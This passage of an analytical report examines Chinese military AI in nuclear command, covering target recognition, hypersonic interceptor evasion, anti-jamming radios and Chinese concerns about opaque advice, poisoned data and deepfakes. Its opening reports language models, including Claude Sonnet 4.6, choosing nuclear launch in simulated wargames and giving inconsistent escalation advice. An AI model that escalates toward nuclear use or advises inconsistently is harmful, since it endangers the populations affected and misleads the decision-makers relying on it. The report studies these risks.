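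Language also affected some models' decisions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. DeepSeek and Qwen changed little between the two languages. Touchent did not test Chinese, the language PLA staff would presumably use.

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that political leaders would neither give up the nuclear decision nor blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That is probably true, but if the program also helped write the briefing, a leader can follow its advice without feeling overruled.

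Some experimental results are worrying even for software that only advises. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A staff officer who asked such a model for advice twice might get two different recommendations. GPT-5.2's response to deadlines also matters, because a leader deciding whether to fire before enemy warheads land has only minutes. Tests without a deadline could make the model look much safer than it would be in that situation.

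## How is AI used to identify and track targets?

A map is enough to target a city, an airfield or a silo, but ships, lorries and submarines move and have to be found first. Chinese engineers have put a lot of work into software that finds them. Most of that work is for conventional war, but it matters for nuclear forces because one of China's main missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and because some of the targets are submarines that carry nuclear weapons.

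### How a classifier labels an object

Target recognition relies on a classifier, a program that learns from labelled images which features go with which label. In an ordinary photograph, these features might be an outline and a shadow. In an infrared image, they might be the positions of hot engines, and in a radar image, the pattern of bright reflections from metal edges. For each new image, the program gives every label a score, such as 92% aircraft carrier, 6% tanker and 2% container ship.

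The scores normally add up to 100%, even when none of the labels is right. If someone shows this program an oil platform, it still divides 100% among three kinds of ship, and it may give one of them a very high score.

Decoys can work because the program recognises features, not the object itself, so a dummy with the right shape and temperature can get the same score as the real thing. Cloud hides ships from ordinary cameras, and rough seas add clutter to radar images. A shortage of examples causes subtler mistakes. The US Navy has 11 aircraft carriers, so a training set may contain hundreds of pictures of the same few ships, many of them in port, and the program could partly learn to recognise the pier. Accuracy also tends to fall in unfamiliar settings, such as a new region, season or camera angle. Published accuracy figures often don't reflect this drop, because researchers usually test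 a program on images from the same collection they trained it on.

A chapter in Saalman's 2019 edited volume described automatic target recognition as still extremely difficult. Classifiers have improved a great deal since then, but a better classifier doesn't provide missing training examples or distinguish a good decoy from a real target.

### What Chinese satellites have found

In 2022, Lin Cunbao and colleagues at the PLA's Space Engineering University made one of the best-known Chinese claims about finding targets from space. They said their software had located small moving objects, including cars and aircraft, with 95% precision in video from Jilin-1, a commercial satellite. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI turns commercial satellite into a spy tracker*, this was nearly seven times better than existing software. Asia Times put the older success rate at 14% and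 reported that when a car disappeared into a tunnel, older programs treated this as a detection error. The new program estimated where the car was heading and picked it up again when it came out.

A car is only a few pixels across in these videos, so this is a respectable result. But it doesn't mean that the satellite finds 95% of cars. In research on detecting objects, precision has a narrow meaning:

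precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

A program that flags 21 objects, 20 of them correctly, has about 95% precision even if it missed a thousand others. In research on tracking, precision usually means the share of video frames in which the program's estimate is close to the object's true position. Lin's team probably meant something like the tracking measure, since they compared their software with programs that lost their targets. Neither measure shows that the software could search a large region for an object that nobody had pointed out.

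A later Asia Times article also went further than the researchers, saying that China had "equipped" Jilin-1 with the software. The researchers had said that it could be uploaded to satellites already in orbit, which suggests that they had tested it on the ground.

The other 2022 claim does involve AI on board a satellite. In *Chinese smart satellite tracks US aircraft carrier in real time, researchers say*, Chen reported on a paper by Yang Fang and colleagues at DFH Satellite, a Beijing company. They said a satellite had automatically detected the carrier USS Harry S. Truman off Long Island, New York, on 17 June 2021 and sent its coordinates to Beijing. The satellite could reportedly analyse more than 200 images a second.

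Processing images on board the satellite saves time. A satellite normally sends its images to the ground for analysis, and Chen wrote that Chinese results on such exercises had usually arrived after the event was over. A satellite that can recognise the ship without help from the ground needs to send only a short message. UN-SPIDER's *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management* describes civilian systems that work the same way and can alert rescuers within minutes.

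Still, the Truman case is one success, reported by the company's own researchers. Chen does not say how many ships the satellite missed or mislabelled. The target was over 300 metres long and was exercising with six other warships. Chen describes only a detection, despite the word "tracks" in the headline, and detecting a ship is much easier than following it for hours.

The Taijing-4 03 satellite, launched on 23 January 2024, carries a radar that works at night and through cloud. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* said the satellite also had AI processors for quickly detecting and identifying targets at sea and at airports. Its image of Naval Station Norfolk, in Virginia, attracted attention when it appeared on the Chinese social media platform Weibo. The EurAsian Times' *China Scans ‘World’s Largest Naval Base’ In USA* said the image showed three aircraft carriers, what looked like two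 destroyers, and four unidentified vessels.

The engineers write less about AI in their own papers. In *Design and On-Orbit Performance of Ku-Band Phase-Array SAR Payload System*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured the radar's sensitivity, antenna and image quality. They mention target recognition as one use of the images but give no accuracy figure. In *Design and in-orbit application of Ku-band high resolution intelligent SAR satellite system*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) list on-board intelligent processing and better target detection among the satellite's innovations. The Norfolk picture shows that the radar works, but not that software labelled the ships. It also does not test whether the system can search for ships, because ships are expected at the world's largest naval base.

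Yan and colleagues' figures also show why ships are easier to find than missile launchers. In its sharpest modes, the radar can distinguish details smaller than a metre, but each image covers at most 20 by 10 kilometres. Covering the South China Sea's roughly 3.5 million square kilometres would take about 17,500 images. In its widest mode, the radar covers a strip 200 kilometres across but can only make out details of about 20 metres or larger. At that resolution, an aircraft carrier is about 17 pixels long and a missile launcher is about one.

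Newer claims about tracking ships go further. *3 satellites to track all?* (Chen) described a Chinese radar satellite about 35,800 kilometres up that followed a moving Japanese-flagged tanker in the South China Sea. A satellite at that height can watch one region continuously. However, the tanker was 340 metres long and had no reason to hide. In February 2026, according to FlightGlobal, the Chinese company MizarVision said satellites had "continuously tracked" the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford after it left Crete. The company also used public flight-tracking software to follow an American patrol aircraft to the area where another carrier was operating. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an analyst who believed that firms like MizarVision buy much of their imagery from satellite operators such as Jilin's.

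Chinese researchers are also adding language models. In spring 2026 a team presented the Air Target Agent System, which breaks a surveillance task into steps and chooses a suitable program for each, according to The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026). Wang Lei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the team would next explore using it in "larger-scale, real application scenarios", so the system was probably still at the research stage.

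Together, these reports make it likely that China can often find large warships, but they are much weaker evidence that it can find small targets that are trying to hide.

### Seekers and missile defences

Like a mobile launcher, a ship can move a long way before a missile arrives, so the missile needs either updates in flight or its own sensor, called a seeker, to find the ship near the end of its flight. A classifier could help the seeker distinguish a carrier from its escorts or a decoy.

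The DF-26 is a road-mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach Guam. The US Defense Department says it can strike ships and land targets. Janes, a defence publisher, examined Chinese television footage of what seems to be an upgraded version. Its fins might help it hit moving targets and get past missile defences, and its flattened nose would leave more room for a seeker. But Janes found no direct evidence of a radar in the nose, and images of a missile's exterior can't show whether its software uses AI.

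Published research on seekers is mostly about conventional weapons. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology said heat-seeking hypersonic missiles could transform conventional warfare, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says it has hypersonic missiles with heat-seeking tech*. The first generation of hypersonic missiles was designed to hit fixed targets. A team at Xidian University reported 90% accuracy in telling a low-flying drone from buildings and trees, according to Asia Times. Another Chinese program recognised heat signatures resembling those of American stealth fighters more than 90% of the time, even with flares as decoys, but these were laboratory tests on simulated targets, according to TechRadar's *China says new AI missile system can track US F-35s*.

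Missiles must also get past interceptors, which the 2015 white paper's nuclear paragraph called missile penetration. A hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to intercept because it manoeuvres, but engineers usually program most of the manoeuvres before launch. In 2022 researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics proposed using reinforcement learning to let the vehicle respond to interceptors during flight. Such a program generally scores points for avoiding simulated interceptors while keeping the target within reach. Unlike work on recognising ships, this research directly serves the white paper's aim.

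The Nanjing paper was part of a much larger effort. For the 2019 volume, Saalman reviewed more than 300 Chinese articles on neural networks and hypersonic vehicles. Only one was explicitly about improving interception, while the vast majority were about getting through missile defences. She quotes a 2018 article by five researchers who wanted to overcome the layered defences around targets such as carrier groups and strategic command centres. Carrier groups are conventional targets, but strategic command centres could be targets in a conventional or nuclear war. Saalman thought the hypersonic vehicles had a strong potential to carry nuclear warheads because they were meant to defeat American missile defences.

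In *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, Osborn (2026) doubted that the Nanjing method had reached a working missile. One of Osborn's reasons is that neural networks are less reliable than simpler kinds of AI, but that is too sweeping, since neural networks now do most image recognition. The stronger objection is that Chinese engineers don't know exactly how the newest American interceptors will behave, so the simulated interceptors they use for training are partly guesses.

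Osborn also sees a possible link between the Nanjing research and a 2025 *Global Times* article that said the DF-17, a missile that carries a glide vehicle, had "stronger defense penetrating capability". This is poor evidence that the missile uses AI, because ordinary manoeuvring would justify the phrase and the DF-17 first appeared in public in 2019, three years before the Nanjing paper.

Most Chinese glide vehicles now in service probably have no nuclear role. Kristensen and colleagues leave the DF-17 out of their count of nuclear forces because nobody has substantiated earlier claims that it could carry a nuclear warhead. They call the longer-range DF-27 dual-capable but think it may end up as a conventional weapon, since China's other missiles already cover the same distances. The clearest nuclear candidate is a system that China tested in July 2021, which sent a glide vehicle around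 the world and, according to the Pentagon, nearly hit its target. AI that helps such a vehicle evade interceptors could serve the white paper's nuclear aim, but no source connects the Nanjing research to that test.

### One missile, two kinds of warhead

The DF-26 makes conventional and nuclear targeting harder to distinguish than any other Chinese missile does. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 300 DF-26 launchers and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them. The Pentagon counts 550 missiles. If each warhead goes on one missile, fewer than one in five missiles has a nuclear warhead available. Even a classifier that identified DF-26 launchers perfectly would give its user almost no information about whether a coming attack was conventional or nuclear.

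Knowing which brigade operates a DF-26 does not settle whether the missile is nuclear or conventional either. One DF-26 brigade, at Korla in Xinjiang, reportedly trains for both nuclear and conventional strikes. Some sources say that crews can swap the warhead quickly, even after loading the missile onto its vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that swapping is harder than this suggests, because nuclear missions require special equipment and staff. China also showed a conventional version, the DF-26D, at its September 2025 parade, so some launchers may be distinguishable.

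This uncertainty could cause two kinds of mistake. Kristensen and colleagues warn that if China prepared to fire conventional DF-26s at an American base, the United States could take this for a nuclear attack and respond with nuclear weapons, or even strike first. If American forces bombed DF-26 launchers to protect their carriers, they might unintentionally destroy nuclear missiles, and Beijing could conclude that a campaign against its deterrent had begun. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces.

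Faster target recognition would make both mistakes more likely if it shortened the time between seeing a launcher and attacking it. It could make them less likely if it reliably distinguished the conventional version from the others, but China might then disguise one version as another.

### Can drones find submarines?

Submarines are the hardest of these targets to find. Light and radar do not travel far through seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound. A classifier can learn to distinguish a submarine's noise from that of whales and merchant ships, but navies guard recordings of missile submarines closely, so researchers have few examples to train it on.

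Some Chinese analysts think AI could allow unmanned underwater vehicles to detect, follow and even attack missile submarines. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they argue that the vehicles are fairly cheap, so a navy could place many of them at choke points, the narrow waters that submarines pass through on the way to their patrol areas. A vehicle that found a submarine could then follow it or keep it out of certain areas. Saalman cites reports that Lin Yang, of the Shenyang Institute of Automation, confirmed that China was developing a series of extra-large unmanned submarines. She also found that Chinese research on swarms often concerned anti-submarine warfare.

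The sceptics about drone swarms in the *Journal of International Studies* made a similar objection, that nobody could deploy enough vehicles to cover the sea. A rough calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. If each vehicle could hear a submarine up to 5 kilometres away (an invented figure), about ten in a line could watch a strait 100 kilometres wide. Each would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole South China Sea at once would take about 45,000. The navy would also need spares, because the vehicles run out of power, and a way for them to report without being detected.

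The choke-point idea therefore works only against submarines that have to pass through choke points near the searcher. American missile submarines leave from bases in Washington state and Georgia, and their missiles have enough range that the submarines don't need to come near China. To find them, Chinese vehicles would have to wait off the American coast or search the open ocean.

China's submarines are in a worse position. China has six that carry nuclear missiles, while the United States has 14. In December 2024, a scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote that researchers were studying AI's effect on submarine survival because China had fewer boats than other nuclear powers and its boats all performed worse. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the early Type 094 boats were about 100 times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones, though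 later boats are probably quieter. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed all six either at their base on Hainan or at a shipyard in the north.

In a war, China would probably keep these submarines in protected waters, either the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea in the north. Even their longer-range missile, the JL-3, cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, and it can reach only the north-west from the Bohai Sea. To threaten Washington, DC, a submarine would have to leave these waters and sail past north-eastern Japan, risking detection by American or Japanese sensors on the way. Cheap underwater drones would make that voyage more dangerous, so this technology probably threatens China's sea-based force more than America's.

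Unmanned vehicles could also start a crisis by accident. Saalman suggested that China might use swarms to follow American submarines carrying low-yield nuclear weapons. The captain of a submarine surrounded by unidentified drones would have trouble telling surveillance from the start of an attack.

### Does retaliation need such precise targeting?

One view is that nuclear retaliation does not require AI to identify and track targets. A state can deter a nuclear attack if it is able to destroy a few of the attacker's cities afterwards, and cities are easy to identify and do not move. Greater precision would add little even against the attacker's missile silos, since many would already be empty. On this view, AI that recognises ships or follows submarines is useful for conventional war.

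The other answer is that a threat to destroy cities may not always be believable. If the United States used one small nuclear weapon against a Chinese base or fleet, and China destroyed an American city in return, China would invite the destruction of its own cities. A leader might prefer to hit a military base with a small warhead, which requires accuracy. As a rule of thumb, a missile that lands twice as close to a hardened target needs only about an eighth of the explosive power to destroy it. The Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, and that the DF-26 and the H-6N bomber's missile are accurate enough for such warheads.

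The first answer is right about China's long-range missiles, which are meant to deter any nuclear attack on China. The second explains why a state with a retaliatory policy might still want some precise regional weapons. But most of the possible targets would be bases and ports with known positions, which a missile can hit accurately without target recognition. The harder problem with the second answer is that a small, accurate warhead that could retaliate against Guam could also be used there first, and no foreign government could tell from the missile which use China intended.

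## How could AI protect nuclear communications against jamming and cyberattack?

Under China's no-first-use pledge, leaders would normally send the order to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Chinese territory, when some command posts, cables and satellite ground stations might have been destroyed. The enemy would probably try to jam whatever still worked. An enemy that expected the order not to get through might be more tempted to attack.

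Jammers can't disrupt fibre-optic cables, but a bomb can cut one, and a mobile launcher hiding in a valley may be far from the nearest connection. Its crew then depends on radio or satellites. Submarines have even fewer options. Kania reported in 2019 that China had at least two main stations sending very low frequency signals to its missile submarines, and that it was just finishing an extremely low frequency system in late 2018. Such stations need huge antennas, so an enemy can easily find and bomb them. Kania thought China might also start using aircraft to relay orders, as the US military does.

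### How noise hides a signal

A receiver can read a message only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else on the same frequency:

signal quality = signal power ÷ (background noise + jamming power)

Signal quality here is the strength of the signal divided by the combined strength of background noise and jamming. A signal of 10 units with background noise of 1 has a quality of 10. If a jammer adds 99 units on the same channel, the quality falls to 0.1 and the message is lost. If the jammer is on a different channel, the quality returns to 10.

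Radars are easier to jam because they rely on a faint echo. When a target doubles its distance from the radar, the echo becomes 16 times weaker, because the signal travels both ways. Noise from a jammer on the target travels only one way and becomes just four times weaker.

Radars can also counter jamming by changing frequency, but they have to do it very quickly. According to Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, a modern jammer can detect a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds, much less time than a typical radar pulse lasts. They therefore simulated a radar that changes frequency within each pulse. In one example, the radar used 6, 14, 14 and 22 megahertz in the four parts of a pulse, while the jammer used 6, 6, 14 and 14, so the jammer blocked only the first and third parts.

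### How a radio learns to avoid a jammer

Traditional anti-jamming radios work without information about the jammer. In frequency hopping, the sender and receiver switch channels in a secret sequence agreed beforehand. In spread spectrum, the sender spreads the signal thinly over a wide band, which makes it harder to detect.

A radio that uses machine learning to resist jamming first analyzes the jamming signal. *Intelligent Anti-Jamming Decision-Making Technology Based on Knowledge Graph and DQN* (Ni, Liu et al., 2025) describes a fairly typical system for a drone. The program checks whether the jammer leaves gaps in time or frequency, and whether it is too weak to matter. It then looks up the type of jamming in a database of countermeasures. If the database has no suitable countermeasure, a reinforcement-learning program chooses the channel, the power and the way data is encoded in the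 signal. The receiver reports how many errors it found, and the system saves settings that worked. In simulations, the system's transmission rate was more than double that of earlier methods, but the success rate of its decisions was only 4.2% higher.

The program learns by keeping a score for each choice. In a simple version, the reward is 1 if the message arrives and 0 if it doesn't:

new score = old score + learning rate × (reward − old score)

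Suppose a radio has four channels and a jammer blocks one at a time, repeating the order 1, 2, 3, 4. If the radio picks channels at random, 75% of its messages get through.

A learning radio keeps 16 scores, one for each combination of the jammer's last channel and the radio's next one. All the scores start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The jammer has just been on channel 2, and the radio tries channel 3. The jammer moves there too, so the message fails and the score stays at 0. The next time the jammer has been on channel 2, the radio tries channel 1. The message arrives, and the score for that combination rises to 0.5, then to 0.75 after another success. Once the radio has found a safe channel to use after each of the jammer's four channels, all its messages get through.

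But a jammer that also learns will detect that the radio always moves to channel 1 after the jammer has been on channel 2, and will move there too. The radio then has to switch to a new pattern, which the jammer can also learn. If both learn perfectly, they end up choosing channels at random, and the radio is back to 75%.

| Jammer | Random hopping | Learning radio |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed pattern | 75% | 100% after training |
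| Learns the radio's habits, and the radio stops learning | 75% | as low as 0% |
| Both keep learning perfectly | 75% | 75% |

Random hopping is also more reliable for a launch order than the 75% figure suggests, because the order can be short and the sender can repeat it. After five tries on random channels, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one copy has arrived. Even if the jammer blocked nine channels out of ten, 44 tries would give a 99% chance. At 100 hops a second, those tries would take less than half a second, assuming the whole order fits into one hop. Learning should help more with traffic that has to flow continuously, such as radar data going to a warning centre.

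### What have Chinese military researchers tested?

*Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Hu, 2025) simulates a larger version of the four-channel example, with ten channels. Hu works at the PLA's Army Engineering University, and Zhang and Wu are at civilian institutions in Nanjing. When the jammer followed a fixed pattern, a radio that hopped between channels in a pseudo-random sequence achieved about 65% of the possible throughput, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning program reached 97%. The researchers' own program, which also predicted how busy each channel would be, came close to 100% with about 80% less training than the ordinary one.

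The team then added a second jammer that could learn and could block three neighbouring channels at once. When this jammer stopped updating its strategy, throughput was about 95%. When it updated as often as the radio, throughput fell to 70%. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that the radio does better if it can learn faster than the jammer, but the radio's operators can't control how fast an enemy's jammer learns. Chinese researchers are also studying jammers that learn. In *Offline Reward Backfilling-based Intelligent Cooperative Jamming Strategy Learning Method*, Yang, Li and colleagues study how several jammers can learn to work together.

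Hopping between channels is less effective against a jammer that reacts to each transmission. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), all from the Army Engineering University, simulated such a jammer in *Achieving Hiding and Smart Anti-Jamming Communication*. Their simulated drone jams any signal it detects with 5,000 times the radio's maximum power, and jams channels indiscriminately when it detects nothing. The radio can hide by spreading its signal, but the widest setting takes up 16 of the 20 megahertz available, so indiscriminate jamming can easily hit it. The radio's program therefore has to choose the channel and the amount of spreading together. Li and colleagues reported nearly 90% higher throughput than with standard reinforcement-learning methods.

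*A Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Anti-Jamming Spectrum-Access Method in LEO Satellites* (Cao, Chu and colleagues, 2025), from the PLA's Space Engineering University, simulates ten users of a low-orbit satellite network under attack from a jamming satellite. The team trained a program on the ground, and each simulated satellite then used it to choose channels based on its own observations. This performed about 97% as well as having one central program control everything, and choosing channels at random performed worst. The test was fairly easy because the jammer changed channels according to fixed probabilities and did not learn.

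The National University of Defence Technology's 63rd Research Institute, in Nanjing, has also worked on satellite links. *An Intelligent Communication Anti-interference Decision Algorithm Based on Multiple Reward Value DDQN* (Ling, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that accounts for the overhead of switching channel or power. In simulation, it reduced the chance of being jammed.

Zhang, Li and Cao's team do not cite nuclear forces or the 2015 white paper as a reason for their work. The connection to nuclear command is an inference, based on nuclear units also using radio and satellites. That inference is reasonable for satellite links, which the Rocket Force is believed to use, but the research would be just as useful to an army brigade or a drone operator.

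### Why a launcher is a difficult case

Radios that learn to avoid jamming need feedback, and a nuclear unit may not be able to give any. In Zhang's simulation, the receiver chooses the next channel and tells the sender over a separate control link. Li's team also relies on a control link. A missile launcher that answers every message could reveal where it is hiding, and a submerged submarine usually can't answer at all. If the jammer blocks the control link, the sender and receiver may end up on different channels. Two fixed ground stations talking through a satellite would have less trouble, since they have little reason to stay silent.

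Another problem for submarines is that the very low frequency band leaves very little room for frequency hopping. The whole band is about 27 kilohertz wide, while each of Zhang's ten channels was 2,000 kilohertz wide.

The radio's measurements of the jamming can also be wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* that even a small measurement error can cause a neural network to choose poorly. In simulation, the programs they trained to tolerate such errors lost little performance, but only when the errors stayed within a limit set in advance. None of the Army Engineering University or Space Engineering University simulations includes a nuclear explosion, which could disturb radio signals far beyond any such limit.

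Liu and colleagues criticise many earlier methods for needing too many training examples to be practical in real time. A radio that trains in peacetime avoids the delay of collecting them during an attack, but a sensible enemy would save its best jamming methods for a war. For launch orders, China would probably do better to keep ordinary frequency hopping as the default and switch to a learning program only when the program is clearly doing better.

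### Quantum keys and other secure links

In her 2019 survey, Kania discussed quantum communication as another way to protect military links. The best-developed form, quantum key distribution, uses single particles of light to share an encryption key. Anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them, so the two sides can detect the eavesdropper.

China already had a quantum network between Beijing and Shanghai and planned a constellation of satellites. Kania thought Xi might use such links, then or in future, to communicate with the Joint Operations Command Centre and the theatre commands. She wrote that it was essentially impossible to verify whether China would extend them to nuclear forces. China later launched a small quantum satellite, Jinan-1, in 2022, and in 2025 scientists reported using it to share encryption keys between China and South Africa, about 12,900 kilometres apart.

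Quantum keys mainly protect secrecy, but a launch order needs above all to arrive and to be genuine. Better keys are useful for war plans, because an enemy who records encrypted plans today might read them years later with a quantum computer. A launch order is of little use to an eavesdropper once the missiles have landed. An enemy can also stop the sender and receiver from making new keys by repeatedly disturbing the light they exchange, and clouds can block a satellite's beam. American experts doubted that the technology was reliable and survivable enough for nuclear command, and Kania thought it would be unwise to rely on it without more proof. Progress since 2019 shows that it works over longer distances, but not that it would survive a war.

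Some Chinese researchers hoped to communicate with submarines using quantum signals carried by blue-green lasers. Kania described the technology as far from mature, and water quality would probably limit it.

She also considered cloud computing and 5G. If data is stored at several sites, losing one need not cut off access to the rest, but bringing sensitive information together could create a single point of failure. 5G could move warning data faster, but its base stations need electricity and cables, so it looks much more useful before an attack than after one.

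### Cyberattack and the pressure to fire early

A cyberattack could disable the computers at either end of a link, and changing channels would not help. In October 2021, analysts at the National University of Defence Technology warned that AI could speed up attacks that "paralyze" nuclear weapons systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The victim would have very little time to detect the attack, issue a warning and work out who was responsible. The analysts thought this could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, especially in a country that planned to launch on warning.

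If Beijing lost contact with a missile brigade during a confrontation with the United States, the cause might be a faulty update, an ordinary criminal or the start of an American attack. Investigators might need weeks to find out which, but leaders who feared losing their missiles might think they had only minutes to act. Other Chinese writers worried that a third country or a terrorist group could use "smart intrusions" to turn nuclear powers against each other.

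The argument is strongest for a country that has only one way to reach its forces. If Beijing can contact the brigade by another route, it has much less reason to treat the silence as an attack.

As a warning, a November 2020 article from the Center for Canadian Studies pointed to the Bush and Obama administrations' attempts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme with cyberattacks. These attempts show that Washington has been willing to use cyberattacks against nuclear systems. But slowing a weapons programme is easier than disabling a command network at a chosen moment, because the attacker can keep trying for years.

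AI could also help the defender by automatically searching China's own systems for weaknesses and intruders. The 2020 and 2021 articles discussed a race in which each side keeps finding flaws in the other's nuclear systems and fixing its own. AI has since become much better at finding software flaws, so such a race now looks less speculative. The defender has full access to its own code, but it has to test every repair carefully because the system must always work. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but it also needs a way into a network that may not be connected to the internet.

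A 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence* recommended that China add backup links, tailor its defences to each piece of infrastructure and make its networks less predictable and harder to map. Backups, like warning sensors, help most when they differ from one another. If each of three links has a 50% chance of surviving an attack, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 87.5%. If all three run the same software and share a flaw, so that an attack disables all of them or none, the chance is still 50%.

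Extra links make it less likely that a real order gets lost, but they also give a hacker more ways to send a false one, since breaking into any one link is enough. Launch crews therefore still need a way to check that an order is genuine without relying on the network that delivered it.

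## What dangers do Chinese writers see in AI-assisted nuclear command, and what must stay under human control?

Most of the dangers that Chinese writers see in AI-assisted nuclear command arise because leaders cannot check the information behind a launch order the way launch crews can check the coded order itself. Some of these writers also doubt that a promise of human control means much if software has prepared everything the human sees.

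### Advice nobody can check

A neural network produces its answer from a huge number of internal settings, without a reason that a person could examine. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar of cyber governance, raised this problem for facilities such as nuclear control systems. According to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Lu thought opaque AI would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system in an emergency. For example, officers who can't trace an alarm to a particular sensor have to accept or reject the whole assessment.

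Yuan also describes a Chinese concern that neither side could tell how the other's AI reaches its decisions or predict what it will do. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that governments may increasingly mistake a technical failure for a hostile act, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

### Poisoned data and forged leaders

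An adversary could corrupt a program's training data. Su and colleagues warn that this could skew the program's advice, and that the damage would be harder to detect because the program is opaque.

A July 2021 article in the *PLA Daily* described how an enemy could mislead an AI program without breaking into it. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary, the enemy works out how the program weighs evidence, then chooses what to show it and what to hide. For example, if an American program treated lorries leaving a garrison at night as a sign of launch preparations, China could send out empty ones. The Jamestown Foundation also calls this data poisoning, though computer scientists usually reserve that term for tampering with training data.

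Chinese analysts also worried in 2021 about deepfakes, which are realistic forged recordings. A fake video of a senior leader could leak to another country's intelligence service, which might take it as evidence of a coming attack. The danger is mainly that forgeries could mislead each side about the other. A forged video should not be able to launch China's missiles, because the crews need a genuine order. Deepfakes spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Su and colleagues point out that deepfakes could have nuclear consequences even if no nuclear system uses AI.

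In 2026 two Chinese military institutes published an analysis of the risk that AI will amplify false data. Noude's summary of the New York Times review does not name the institutes or explain how this would happen. One possibility is that several programs process the same false report and their outputs look like separate confirmations.

Suppose leaders think there is a 1% chance that an attack is under way, which is odds of 1 to 99. Then three reports arrive, each of which would multiply the odds by ten if it were independent of the others:

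three independent reports: 1/99 × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 10, or a probability of about 91%

one report repeated three times: 1/99 × 10 ≈ 0.1, or a probability of about 9%

A briefing that doesn't trace each report back to its origin would look the same in both cases.

### Too much trust and too little time

Lu worries that leaders will doubt AI. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the 2026 Tsinghua collection that they may instead rely too much on advice from AI, or from people and organisations that use it. The two worries are compatible, because someone who can't inspect an AI's reasoning has little basis for deciding when to trust it.

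Exercises could make over-trust worse. An officer who overrules a good program during an exercise will usually turn out to be wrong and will learn to stop overruling it. That lesson is sensible given what the exercises cover, but they can't include a deception nobody has thought of yet.

Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies wrote in April 2025 that AI in NC3 could increase the risk of nuclear escalation. According to the Jamestown Foundation's short summary, the problems include miscalculation and vulnerable systems, and they get worse as AI becomes more embedded in nuclear infrastructure. Qi writes that AI speeds up both decisions and strikes, so an isolated incident could turn into a military confrontation faster than commanders can contain it, especially if the two sides have no working crisis channel.

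Very short decision times are already a problem. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an airbase near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. China would normally have longer against an American attack. But Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force senior colonel, who said in 2020 that China's nuclear reaction time was "within a few minutes" and that it could retaliate before enemy warheads landed. Yang may have been boasting, but if this is true, people have to make their part of the decision within those minutes.

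Chinese optimists, including those writing in the *Journal of Intelligence*, reply that better information would reduce misjudgement and give leaders more time. Their argument is strong for accidental errors, such as false alarms caused by sunlight on a satellite's sensor, but weaker against an enemy who adapts to fool a new program. The extra time also helps only if leaders use it to check the warning, and they might fire sooner instead. The case for AI is therefore stronger in peacetime than in war, when deception is much more likely.

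### What has Beijing promised?

In a December 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China called on countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control, but did not define "relevant". It also asked countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on something more specific in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers a single decision, and people have since read more into it:

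- Shanahan takes the agreement to cover the "authorization or execution" of a launch, which would include what happens after the order.
- Sun Chenghao, in the Tsinghua collection, describes it as a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control". Taken literally, that would cover the weapons at all times.
- Jiang thinks the aim is to stop other people, as well as machines, from making unauthorised decisions, so that national leaders keep absolute control.

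Jiang's reading suits the Chinese system particularly well because, according to AI Frontiers, China's "Chairman Responsibility System" gives only the CMC chairman the authority to launch nuclear weapons. On Jiang's reading, a disobedient general would violate the principle just as much as a program that launched a missile.

In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China went back to the phrase "relevant weapons systems". The phrase appears in a discussion of military AI in general, where broader language is natural, so it may not be a retreat from the Lima wording. In June 2026, Sun still treated the Lima agreement as a foundation for cooperation.

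Diplomats have been slow to build on the Lima agreement. The two governments had held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva six months before it. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had taken place by May 2026. Later that May, they agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. In September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

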